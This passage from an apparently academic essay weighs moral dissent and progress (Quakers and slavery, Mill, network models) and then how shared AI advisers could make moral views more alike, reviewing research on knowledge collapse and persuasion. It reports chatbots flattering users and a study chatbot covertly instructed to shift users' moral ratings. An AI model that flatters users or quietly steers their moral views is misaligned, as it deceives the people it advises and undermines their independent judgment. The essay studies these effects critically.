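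John Woolman, a tailor and travelling preacher from New Jersey, was gentler. When neighbours asked him to write their wills, he refused to include clauses leaving slaves to their children, and sometimes the owner then freed the slave. When he stayed with slaveholders, he left money for the people who had waited on him. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting agreed to exclude from its business any member who bought or sold slaves, and sent Woolman and others to visit slaveholding members and persuade them to free their slaves. Lay, by then very old, lived just long enough to hear of it. In 1774 the Yearly Meeting told local meetings to disown members who traded in slaves, and in 1776 to disown those who would not free their slaves.

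The dissenters produced some evidence of the kind that Zollman's researchers look for. Lay and Woolman lived without slaves or slave-made goods, which showed that a Quaker could do so. Anthony Benezet, a Philadelphia schoolmaster, began teaching black children around 1750, and later reported that he had found as great a variety of talents among them as among white children. His teaching tested a common defence of slavery, that black people were less capable than white people, and the results contradicted it. Owners who freed their slaves could find out whether they managed without them.

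Lay and Woolman also made people notice what they already had reason to believe. The neighbours surely knew that parents love their children, but had perhaps never applied this to the girl's parents. Whether noticing this counts as new evidence depends on one's view of morality. For an expressivist like Blackburn, a slaveholder who comes to share the grief he has caused has improved the outlook from which he judges. A realist could say that he now sees a fact he had overlooked.

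The dissenters produced no experiment showing that slavery was wrong. Benezet's pupils disproved a claim about ability, but someone who thought that the Bible permitted slavery could accept his results and keep his slaves. The Quakers did not regularly gather the most relevant testimony, because enslaved people had no voice in the meetings that decided about them. Some reformers also saw evidence where there was none, taking the war that reached the Pennsylvania frontier in the 1750s as God's punishment for the Quakers' sins, including slaveholding.

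Changes in who was judging also helped. The historian Jean Soderlund showed in *Quakers and Slavery* (1985) that slaveholders dominated the Yearly Meeting's leadership early in the century but were a small minority of it by the late 1750s. The clerk of a Quaker meeting looks for the general sense of those present instead of taking a vote, so a few respected members could delay a decision for years. Pennsylvania's Quakers also depended much less on slaves than the planters of Barbados did, so they had less to lose by agreeing.

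The Quakers reached agreement partly by expelling people. Most slaveholding members gave in after 1776, and the meetings disowned some who refused. The researchers in Zollman's models agree because the evidence reaches everyone, but a member who freed his slaves to avoid expulsion may have learned nothing. *On the Relation between Epistemic Progress and Moral Progress* examines whether moral progress requires people to make more accurate moral judgments. What the member believed made little difference to the people he freed, but his neighbours could not treat his consent as a sign that the argument had convinced him.

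The Quakers expelled Lay in 1738 and slaveholders in 1776. Expulsion can enforce a false view as easily as a true one, but the 1776 decision came after decades of argument, when the Quakers had heard both sides and seen some members live by the new rule.

### Where morals differ from medicine

Moral experiments can have victims. If a town divided over smacking, for example, some of its children might be among them. Popper and Hänni accept that anyone who acts in order to learn whether an act is wrong must run a real risk of doing wrong. They think this is often worth it because the knowledge helps with later choices, but the person wronged may get none of the benefit. Doctors face a similar problem in medical trials and deal with it by asking for patients' consent and stopping a trial that goes badly, but nobody asked slaves for their consent.

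This weakens the case for trying unpopular practices on other people, but not the case for dissenters like Lay, who tested a view by giving something up. A person who refuses to own slaves risks mostly his own comfort. The majority's practice is also an experiment, and it may have had victims for centuries. A community that worries about the victims of experiments therefore has a reason to tolerate people who abstain from its customs, and to be more careful with people who want to do to others what custom forbids.

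In moral inquiry, the views being tested also influence how people judge the results. Doctors who favour different treatments can agree that 480 out of 1,000 patients recovered. A planter and a freed man might disagree about whether a farmer growing his own food was working. Sharing more evidence may not lead them to agree, so the argument that a community will settle on the better view is weaker in morals than in medicine. But this problem also makes dissenters more necessary, especially those who have suffered under the practice, because without them perhaps nobody would question how the others interpret the results.

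However, anyone can accuse the judges of bias, including a crank whose own experiment has failed. A partial safeguard is to ask people who have lived under both arrangements. Mill used a similar test for pleasures, trusting the preference of those who have known both. Former slaves could compare slavery with freedom, and Anderson's point about who fled in which direction relies on their judgment. The test works less well for smacking, because no one can live through a whole childhood both with and without it.

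Societies also tend to punish moral dissenters. Lay lost his membership for dissenting, whereas a chemist who leaves a crowded method improves her chance of a prize. So we have little reason to expect selfish people to spread themselves over rival moral views, and a society will probably have fewer dissenters than would be best for it. This weakens Kitcher's claim that ambition can replace a philosopher-monarch, and strengthens Mill's complaint about neighbours who deter dissent by punishing it.

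Punishment also affects which dissenters a society hears. Cautious people with doubts keep quiet, and those who speak are often the most certain or the least concerned about what others think. Lay's fellow Quakers could easily dismiss him as a madman, while members who privately agreed with him had a good reason not to say so. Popper and Hänni would punish moral pioneers less harshly, even when they make large mistakes. That is sensible when the pioneers refuse to take part in a custom or argue against it. But if a pioneer's mistake has harmed someone else, a lighter punishment leaves the victim to bear more of the harm from the experiment.

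## What happens to these arguments when everyone consults one AI adviser?

Suppose that every parent in the town now asks the same AI system about smacking. The system might do four different things for them:

1. It might relay evidence, collecting what each family has seen and passing all of it on to anyone who asks.
2. It might give a verdict on whether smacking is right, which the parents adopt.
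3. It might set the options, by mentioning some ways of dealing with a disobedient child and leaving out others.
4. It might answer privately, so that no parent sees the answers her neighbours get.

A chatbot often does all four at once. A mother asking about a child who bites may get a summary of research, a recommendation and a list of three techniques, in a chat that nobody else reads. But each of these affects dissent differently, and some are a bigger problem for Mill's argument than for Kitcher's or Zollman's.

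### Relaying everyone's evidence

An adviser that relays all the evidence makes the town into a complete network, even though a drawing of the town, with the adviser in the middle and a line to each parent, would look much like the centre of Zollman's wheel. If ten people give the adviser their results and hear everybody else's, they know what they would know if all ten talked to one another, which would take 45 links. The person at the centre of a wheel passes on only her own results, and in Zollman's simulations the wheel was more reliable than the complete network.

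A famous doctor who publishes only her own cases could be the centre of a wheel network. An AI system cannot easily fill this position because it treats no patients and raises no children, so its evidence comes from other people. The more fully it relays that evidence, the closer the community comes to a complete network, however few people each parent used to know. In Zollman's study, four of the five most reliable six-person networks were so sparse that removing any link would have split them in two. A relay that everybody used would turn each of them into a complete network at once.

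As in any complete network, this does harm only when the evidence is weak and people are quick to give up on an option. The adviser could also tell parents about the experiences of families they would never have met, which Mill would have welcomed. But moral evidence is rarely plentiful or clear, so the danger is greater for a question like smacking than for most medical questions.

A relay also lacks one protection of a complete network, in which people hear everyone's results directly and honest results can outweigh those of a biased researcher. If all the results pass through one system, a fault in that system distorts all of them, and people have no other source to check it against.

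The adviser's evidence may also come from its own earlier answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of AI systems that look up documents they wrote themselves, describes a writer who asks a chatbot for the best films of all time and bases an article on its list. AI-detection software would not flag the article, because a person wrote it, but the substance is the chatbot's. If twenty parents asked the adviser about smacking and then wrote online articles based on its answer, the adviser could later find twenty articles in agreement and report wide support. Writers have always borrowed from the same sources, but AI makes such articles much easier to produce.

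### One verdict for everyone

The researchers A, B, C and D abandoned a good treatment because they all heard the same two bad results. In an invented variation on Zollman's example, they consult an adviser before running any tests. It collects their credences in the new treatment, 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66, and reports the average, 0.4975. All four adopt this figure and, since it is below 0.5, use the old treatment, so nobody tests the new one.

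Now suppose that B had started at 0.52 instead of 0.49. The average would be 0.505, and all four would test the new treatment.

| B's starting credence | Average | Testing without the adviser | Testing with the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.4975 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.505 | 3 | 4 |

Without the adviser, B's change of mind raises the number of researchers testing from two to three. With the adviser, the same change takes the community from no one testing to everyone testing, because a shared figure always puts everyone on the same side of 0.5.

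Even in the lucky version, everybody may give up on the new treatment when it is better. Each test still has a 0.4 chance of a bad result, and three or four bad results out of four would make everybody give up. The chance of that is about 0.18. Without the adviser, B, C and D would run three tests, and D is hopeful enough to continue unless all three go badly. The chance of that is only 0.064.

The researchers could avoid this by deferring less. If each moved only halfway towards the average of 0.4975, C's credence would be about 0.504 and D's about 0.579, and both would still test the new treatment. People who treat the verdict as one opinion among others can still differ somewhat in their views.

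A shared verdict has the same effect on Kitcher's chemists. Real chemists would probably disagree about the methods, and some would build models because they thought models more promising. An adviser that everyone believes would remove these disagreements and recreate the community in Kitcher's story, where everyone uses X-rays. Even if the adviser ranks the methods correctly, harm results when everyone acts on the ranking in the same way.

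On the other hand, a shared adviser could resemble Kitcher's philosopher-monarch. It could track how many chemists are using each method, information that Muldoon and Weisberg doubted scientists have. It might tell a chemist that X-rays are more promising but that 90 people are already using them. She could then accept the ranking and still choose to build models, either to win the prize or to help the community.

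Such an experiment is harder to arrange in morals. Suppose the adviser rates smacking children as probably right, but recommends that ten families in every hundred stop doing it so that the town can compare the results. If it hides its rating from those families, it deceives them. If it reveals the rating, it asks them to do what is probably worse for their own children so that others can learn. It could ask for volunteers, but parents who trusted its rating might not come forward.

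A verdict also gives people an answer without the reasons for it. Hila (2024) argues in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that language models can pass on reliable information but have no reasoned grasp of why it is true, and that people who rely on them have less incentive to understand it themselves. This resembles Mill's complaint about dead dogma. A society can perhaps manage with many people who cannot defend its moral beliefs, provided that some people can. Hila worries that the habit spreads through the professions too, which may leave fewer people able to notice a wrong verdict.

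### Who assumes infallibility when nobody is silenced?

Mill's censor decides a question for other people and keeps the opposing arguments from them. The parents in the town decide for themselves, and any of them could read the case against smacking.

The company that runs the adviser comes closest to the censor. Its staff influence how the system answers moral questions, and so what millions of people hear. But newspaper editors also choose which opinions to print, and they can do so without assuming they are infallible, because readers can buy another paper. The company would be in the censor's position if it made the system withhold the case against an opinion and people had no other way to hear it. If people could hear that case elsewhere but had stopped looking, the company would have much of a censor's power without having forbidden anything.

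The parents do not assume infallibility either. Mill allows people to rely on an opinion that others are free to refute, as most of Newton's readers relied on his physics. Each parent can likewise reason that if the adviser were wrong about smacking, somebody would have noticed by now. This is sensible while other people are still checking, but if everybody reasons this way, nobody checks, and the adviser's opinion has not survived any attempt to refute it. The town then acts as though the adviser could not be wrong, although no one in it believes that.

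Mill's infallibility argument is not an objection to this town, because people there are still free to dissent. But under his argument about half-truths, they also need to hear the neglected part of the truth. The adviser could provide that by giving everyone who asked the best case on each side, though it would still be closer to a devil's advocate than to an earnest opponent.

### Options that never come up

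In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) had two language models each list twenty languages, 100 times over. Both models are small and old by today's standards. The lists included Italian 508 times and a sign language only once, although by Peterson's figures about 72 million people use sign languages and 68 million speak Italian. The lists contain no false statements, but a reader who knew nothing about sign languages would not learn that they belonged there.

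It is harder to dispute what an adviser leaves out than what it says. If the adviser tells parents that smacking is right, a parent who doubts this can argue. But if it suggests smacking, sending the child to his room or stopping his pocket money, and never suggests asking him why he misbehaved, a parent who has not thought of asking has no claim to dispute.

Kitcher's prize cannot draw a chemist from a crowded method to one she has never heard of. In Zollman's model, good results can bring people back to an option they have dropped, provided somebody is still testing it, but an option nobody has considered produces no results. Even the occasional exploration that protects some simulated communities works only on options their members know about.

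*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) connects such omissions with an older idea about the news, that how often people hear about a subject influences how important they think it is, and so what politicians discuss. If a few AI systems supply most of what people know, the companies behind them gain this influence.

Omission can also turn a true answer into one of Mill's half-truths. The Decoder's article on Peterson's work reports his example of a person who asks what causes inflation and is told "monetary policy". Many economists would defend that answer, but someone who heard nothing else would not know that there were other explanations. This would be the "quiet suppression" that Mill feared, and it could happen without anyone intending it.

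An adviser could also widen people's choices, for example by describing how children are raised in countries that nobody in the town has visited. But if every parent gets the same list of approaches, the whole town may miss any approach the list leaves out.

### Answers that nobody else hears

People who use a search engine see a list of sources, some of which disagree. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) contrasts this with conversational AI, which combines the sources into a single authoritative answer, so users no longer need to compare them. The disagreement among the sources still exists, but users do not see it unless they ask.

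People who consult the same adviser also do not see what it has told others, and this can make them much too confident. Suppose a mother has no opinion about smacking, and the adviser is right about such questions four times out of five. If it approves of smacking, her credence that smacking is right should be 0.8. She then talks to three neighbours who also approve. If she assumes that each of them worked it out separately and is as reliable as the adviser, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 to 1, and her credence rises above 0.99. But if all three simply took the adviser's word, they have told her nothing new, and her credence should still be 0.8. Their errors are correlated, but she can't see this because the consultations were private.

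Private advice can also hide differences between families. Suppose the adviser gives parents different answers, so that some of them stop smacking. Parents can learn from this variety only if they compare results. If they take every later question to the adviser too, and it doesn't pass on what other families have found, they are like Zollman's researchers with all the links between them removed. They may settle on different practices and never discover which is better.

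But privacy can also protect dissenters, including people who would otherwise be afraid to follow a thought to its conclusion. An atheist baker in a pious town could discuss his doubts with a private adviser without losing customers. He would understand his own opinion better, but the town wouldn't hear it until he was willing to speak.

### Simulated scientists who ask an AI

In *Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025) simulated communities of 100 scientists, each searching for a higher-scoring way of working. A way of working consists of twenty yes-or-no choices, and the value of each choice depends on five others. In each round, a scientist may copy a more successful colleague, change one of her own choices, or ask an AI system that can advise on four of the twenty. She keeps a change only if it improves her score.

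O'Brien and colleagues tested two uses of AI. With "AI as Oracle", the system reviews what others have found, and scientists consult it instead of learning from colleagues. With "AI as Quant", it analyses complex data, and scientists consult it instead of exploring for themselves. In the basic versions, the Oracle passes on the four choices of a scientist picked at random from the ten most successful, and the Quant passes on those of the most successful one. Neither takes account of who is asking. The team also tried a personalised system, which tests every combination of the four choices and recommends the one that best fits the scientist's other sixteen.

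They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. They also simulated communities without AI and mixed communities in which only half the scientists had the personalised system. The table shows the long-run results when scientists asked the AI at a quarter or three quarters of their opportunities.

| | Asked a quarter of the time | Asked three quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI as Oracle | Personalised community did best | Mixed community did best |
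| AI as Quant | Personalised community did best, with the mixed one close behind | Mixed community did best, and the one without AI beat the personalised one |

Communities with the impersonal Oracle did well in the early rounds but soon settled on a poorer solution. The impersonal version of the Quant was the worst at every setting. The scientists' methods also became alike faster with impersonal advice than with no AI.

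In the earlier example of parents' habits, the most successful family explains its rules and does not smack, and scores 9. If an adviser tells every family to stop smacking because the best one has, following the advice would lower the score of parents who smack without explaining from 6 to 4. They refuse, and waste a turn they could have used to try something else. A personalised adviser that could advise only on smacking would tell them to carry on, which is right given their other habits but would leave them stuck at 6.

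Mixed communities did well because members with the AI made quick gains at first, and members without it kept exploring after its advice stopped helping. Personalised advice was also more useful on a very rugged landscape, where asking the AI often continued to help.

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) extended the model in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*. In their version, the AI can advise on ten of the twenty choices, and in its impersonal form it recommends the choices of the most successful scientist. This impersonal advice reduced variety by 25 per cent on average. It still helped when scientists consulted the AI only moderately often and the AI's half of the problem was nearly independent of the other half. When the two halves depended on each other, the advice had no effect or made the community worse off. Communities whose members could explore most of the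 problem themselves often benefited at first but ended up worse off.

Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. Choosing at random among the top tenth of scientists helped only where impersonal advice already worked. Personalised advice helped on many more kinds of problem, especially when the scientists spent their own time on choices the AI could not advise on.

Both studies assume that people can immediately see how well they are doing. A simulated scientist refuses any advice that would lower her score, so a shared adviser can only waste her time or lead her to the same local peak as everyone else. Parents have no score to check, and would follow bad advice about smacking if it sounded convincing. Fazelpour and colleagues acknowledge that useless or misleading advice is probably worse for real scientists than for simulated ones, and it is surely worse for parents too.

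Unlike any moral adviser, the personalised system also has access to each scientist's methods and the true value of every change it considers. A moral adviser would have to guess both, and might fit its answers to what the user already believes. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that personalisation can strengthen people's biases in this way. Their model cannot show this effect because its scientists have no beliefs to be biased about, so their good results for personalised advice do not support an adviser that tells each parent what she wants to hear.

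### Knowledge collapse

O'Brien and Fazelpour's scientists look for one best solution, so they lose nothing by agreeing once they have found it. Peterson, however, is concerned with the range of what a society knows. He defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is available and worth having. It can happen even if the neglected books are still in the library, because nobody thinks they are worth seeking out.

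Peterson represents the truth as a bell-shaped curve, with common knowledge in the middle and rare knowledge in the tails. In each round, 25 people decide whether to acquire a piece of knowledge. They can draw one from the whole curve, like someone who spends weeks in an archive. Or they can get one from an AI system, which may take less effort but supplies only pieces within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, a little over half of the curve. The 100 most recent pieces make up the public's picture of the truth.

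People earn more when the piece of knowledge they add brings the shared picture closer to the truth. Rare knowledge therefore becomes more valuable as it disappears, and people can learn this from earnings in earlier rounds. Every ten rounds a new generation takes over and treats the picture it inherits as all there is to know.

Peterson measured the gap between the public's picture and the truth on a scale from 0, where they match, to 1, where they have nothing in common. After nine generations the gap was 0.09 if AI knowledge cost the same as any other, 0.22 if it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if it was half price. The half-price gap is more than four times the first one. (Peterson's text says 3.2 times, which doesn't fit his own figures.)

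The gap was smaller when people quickly learned the value of rare knowledge, and when the AI covered more of the curve. Without new generations, the public lost some rare knowledge, but the loss did not keep growing. The collapse therefore depends heavily on new generations not knowing what earlier ones dropped.

Peterson offers the curve only as a metaphor, and it fits morality badly in one respect. His model defines rare knowledge as part of the truth, so losing it always takes the public further from the truth. But a moral view may be rare because it is false. If nobody still believed that slavery was good for slaves, the range of opinion would be narrower, but society would be no further from the truth about slavery. Mill would still want people to know the arguments for that view, so that they understood why it is wrong.

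The people in Peterson's model also earn a reward for bringing back neglected truths, which gives them a chance to prevent the collapse. The Quakers, by contrast, expelled Benjamin Lay for speaking out against slavery. A society that punishes its moral dissenters would presumably lose neglected truths faster than the one in Peterson's model.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe another way for a society to lose knowledge in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper that has not been peer-reviewed. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. Someone who works hard at a decision learns about her own situation and adds a little to the shared knowledge. For example, a mother who thinks carefully about how to discipline her son may learn something about children that she passes on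 to her friends. If an AI system recommends what to do in her case, it saves her that effort, and her friends learn nothing from her.

This could happen even if the recommendations were excellent. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a research summary from the MIT Stone Center, describes a model in which modestly accurate AI can be beneficial on balance, but very accurate agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, does more harm than good. If general knowledge falls below a critical level, people have less reason to learn, and knowledge and learning can decline together.

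*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that the risk is real, but objects that the collapse depends on how much AI help reduces people's effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also questions their assumption that AI cannot create general knowledge. In morals, an AI system might well produce a new argument that everyone could use. But it cannot find out for itself what living under a rule is like, so that part of general knowledge would still have to come from people.

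### One model or several?

If one shared adviser is dangerous, a society might use several that differ. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested how many are best when AI systems learn from text that AI systems have written. They divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small language model. After training, each model generated new text. Hodel and West mixed this text together, divided it equally again for the next round of training, and did this ten times. After each round they measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

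A single model did best at first because it was trained on all the original data, but it soon deteriorated. Sixteen models began badly because each was trained on only a small share of the data, and then improved. Four models had the best average performance over the ten rounds. The best number of models rose as the rounds went on, and when the models were larger it reached sixteen by the tenth round. Replacing a tenth of the generated text with real text in each round made little difference to the best number.

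Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns almost nothing from its own output, but may learn something from the output of a model trained on different text. Mill thought that people with different half-truths could correct one another in much the same way. This only works if the models really differ, so several advisers that learned from the same text and gave the same answers about smacking would be little better than one.

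These models were very small, and Hodel and West did not study people who take advice from them. Their test also needs a fixed body of good text for comparison. On moral questions, the obvious choice would be existing writing. By that standard, a model trained on English writing from 1700 would have scored well for predicting that slavery was acceptable, and Benjamin Lay's book would have counted as an error.

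## Is there evidence that AI advisers make people's moral views more alike?

The simulations show what a shared adviser could do to a community. The claim that real advisers are already doing this to people's moral views has four links:

1. Many people ask AI systems for moral advice.
2. The systems give different people much the same answers.
3. People change their views after hearing the answers.
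4. As a result, the views of a whole population become more alike.

The fourth link does not follow from the other three. Suppose one mother rates the wrongness of smacking at 2 on a ten-point scale, and another rates it at 8. If an adviser tells both that the answer is 5, and each moves a third of the way towards it, they end at 3 and 7, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4. If it tells each that she is a little too lenient, and each moves up by one point, they end at 3 and 9. The adviser has influenced both, but they are still 6 points apart. If it agrees with each of them, the gap stays the same, or grows as they become more confident.

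### How many people ask

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys and usage data to estimate that up to 20 per cent of people who use chatbots regularly ask them for personal advice. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which nearly one in five Britons said they turned to AI for such advice. The figure is higher among heavy users. Of the 121 participants in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 87 per cent used chatbots at least a few times a week, 45 per cent asked a chatbot about personal decisions that often, and 12 per cent never asked about them.

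Most of the personal advice people seek from the chatbot Claude is not about morality. Its maker, Anthropic, analysed a sample of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, one per user, for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). In roughly 6 per cent of them, someone wanted to know what to do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76 per cent of these. Ethics, parenting, spirituality and other topics made up the rest, about 1.4 per cent of all the conversations.

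That figure understates how often moral questions come up, because Anthropic filed each conversation under its main topic. A man who asks whether to leave his sick wife would count under relationships. But Claude's users are not typical of the public, and 22 per cent of those seeking guidance mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources.

The first link also requires that people consult the same adviser, and the evidence for this is stronger. The most popular chatbots have more people to advise than any newspaper columnist or priest has ever had. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT and over 150 million for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

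### How alike the answers are

The best evidence on moral answers comes from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI models 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, on which its members had made 51,776 judgments. In one dilemma, a parent of two asks whether it is all right to refuse to pay for a brother's graduate school. The models answered each dilemma as many times as people had, so that the researchers could compare how the models' verdicts and people's verdicts were divided.

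The models' verdicts matched the forum's when nearly everybody there agreed, but when people were divided, the models often gave one verdict much more often than the other. In the most divided dilemmas, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from OpenAI's models differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points on average. If people split evenly, a 34-point difference means that the model gives one of the two verdicts 84 times in 100. Two people who each asked it once would then get the same verdict about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if each had asked a random forum member.

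The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 kinds, such as honesty and care. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up 35.2 per cent of theirs. Nine of the ten were the same on both lists, so the models appealed mainly to the values that people appeal to most. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5 per cent of people's.

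Reddit users are not a representative sample of humanity, so this gap shows only how the models differ from one community. Shi and Haupt studied another community, professional philosophers, in *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*. They gave seven models the profiles of 277 philosophers and asked the models to answer 100 philosophical questions as each philosopher would. Answers were scored from 0 (reject) to 1 (accept). Their variance, a measure of how spread out they are, was 0.071 for the real philosophers and between 0.020 and 0.040 for the models. The models relied on stereotypes. For instance, they assumed that specialists in ancient philosophy are far more likely than others to follow Aristotle on practical reason, but there was hardly any difference among the real philosophers. The study bears on advice only indirectly, because imitating 277 people is a different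 task from advising one.

Using different companies' models reduces this sameness less than one might expect, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had guessed independently among three wrong answers. The larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Russo and colleagues' results also suggest that different models lean the same way. The best single models differed from the human verdicts by an average of 25 percentage points, and pooling the verdicts of all the models reduced this only to 22. Pooling should have helped much more if the models had leaned in different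 directions.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, give a more hopeful picture, though of factual claims and not moral verdicts. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 forms of request taken from real chats. They broke the responses into almost 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They then scored each model's variety as the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. In three of the four families of models, newer versions were mostly more varied than older ones. GPT-5 had the highest score of any model, 2,621, but the first 40 pages of Google results scored 3,110. (The paper puts this gap at 18.6 per cent, but its own figures give 15.7 per cent.) Different families also made quite different claims, so someone who asked several of them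 would learn more than someone who asked one.

All these tests questioned a model without a real person in the conversation, and the answers may be less alike when there is one. Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 how to divide a £97 prize between the winner and a malaria charity, and in all 20 tries it recommended giving everything to the charity. When the same model chatted with people who had to make this decision, and suggested an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average. Human advisers suggested £35.90. In conversation, the model's suggestions were close to what people were already inclined to do.

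### Whether people change their minds

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five, and got arguments for both answers. They then showed 767 Americans an argument for one answer or the other. People's judgments moved towards the advice they had read, even when they knew that a chatbot had written it, and they underestimated how much it had affected them. This is evidence that AI advice influences moral judgments, but an adviser that sometimes argues for one side and sometimes for the other would make people's views less alike as easily as more alike.

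Later experiments have tested why people follow such advice. *Justification optional* reports one in which 1,269 people accepted advice no more readily with an ethical justification than without one. This was also true when they thought the advice came from a human moral adviser. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used everyday conflicts between self-interest and generosity, like whether to offer your partner the last slice of pizza. In their first study, participants rated a human philosopher as more trustworthy than an AI system but found the same advice equally persuasive from either. In the second, an AI system that had just given them irrelevant answers influenced them as much as one that had answered well. In the third, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it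 less persuasive.

These people mostly deferred, but no more to AI than to a person. Even though the two kinds of adviser were equally persuasive, they can affect a society differently, because a town's parents can defer to hundreds of friends who disagree with one another.

Teng and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can be used to deliberately change people's moral views. Fifty-three young people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, including a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to raise ratings below 5 and lower those above 5, and another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

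| | Before | Just after | About two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts the chatbot argued were worse (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Acts the chatbot argued were less bad (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Acts discussed without moral argument (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they did not notice the attempt to influence them. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people rate something a second time, and the third row would not reveal this because it mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule this out as the explanation. But the sample was small, and the experiment shows what a chatbot can do when instructed to move users towards the middle of a scale, an instruction that ordinary chatbots are not given.

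Advice also affects what people report doing. Luettgau and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 people, representative of the British public, talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for twenty minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 per cent of a comparison group who had only chatted about their hobbies. The 16-point difference is a better measure of the effect, because some people seem to say they followed advice whatever it was about. Among those who discussed health, career or relationships, the share was 77.7 per cent when the chatbot knew personal details about the user and 73.6 per cent when it did not. The advice concerned each person's own situation, so thousands of people could follow it without becoming more alike.

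The effect disappeared when Maier and colleagues measured what people did with money. They told participants that a lottery would pay one winner £97, which would be split with the charity as the winner had decided. Before deciding, some discussed the split with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experiment had 572 participants, including about 149 human advisers. Those advised by AI gave £25.80 on average, those advised by a person £28.30, and those without advice £30.40. None of the differences was statistically significant. The reported margins of error are consistent with AI advice reducing donations by up to about £10 or raising them by up to about £1, compared with no advice. A large increase is therefore unlikely, but a modest drop is possible.

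The participants rated the AI advisers as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but still did what they would have done anyway. One explanation is that the AI system affirmed what the user was doing or planning in 87 per cent of the chats, whereas human advisers did so in 47 per cent. Anthropic, which counted only excessive agreement or praise, found it in 9 per cent of its guidance conversations overall and in 25 per cent of those about relationships.

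People have mostly worried that flattering AI advisers leave users' mistakes uncorrected, but flattery also leaves users' differences of opinion in place. Anthropic says that it has halved the rate of flattery in relationship advice between two versions of Claude. If companies build advisers that stick to their own view under pressure, users will get franker advice, but that advice will also vary less from one user to another.

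A few users defer to AI much more than the participants in these experiments did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations, some with over 200 exchanges, in which people kept asking an AI system whether their spending, dating or gaming was all right. They accepted its verdicts with replies like "I'll do it" and adopted its standards.

### Whether a population's views converge

The fourth link is the weakest. An experiment could test it by giving some groups a shared adviser for several months, giving others none, and comparing how spread out their moral views were before and after. The experiments above compare averages, and an average can stay the same while people's views move closer to it, so Maier and colleagues' result does not settle the question.

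Teng and colleagues' figures show that a chatbot can change people's moral ratings without making them more alike. Their chatbot pushed everyone towards the same point on the scale, yet among the 47 people whose high ratings it tried to lower, the standard deviation, another measure of spread, grew from 0.69 to 1.21 over the two weeks. This was partly because the acts had been chosen for their high ratings, so there was little spread to begin with. But it also means that some people moved a long way and others hardly at all.

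*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to find convergence outside the laboratory. They suggest that models learn people's beliefs from their writing, repeat these beliefs to users, and later learn from what those users write. Besides simulating this loop, they analysed records of real conversations with OpenAI's models and found that the conversations suddenly became less diverse after the company released new versions, and stayed that way. The timing is some evidence that the models caused the change, since public opinion does not usually shift just when new software is released. But a new version may also attract different users or be used for different tasks, and people may talk to a chatbot about a narrower range of things without changing their moral opinions.

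A second kind of evidence comes from writing. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review studies that found less variety of style on Reddit, in scientific papers and in peer-reviewed journals as people began to write with AI. They argue that the same thing may happen to perspectives and ways of reasoning. That may be so, but less variety in style doesn't show less variety in moral views, since two people can use the same assistant to write similarly polished letters for and against the death penalty.

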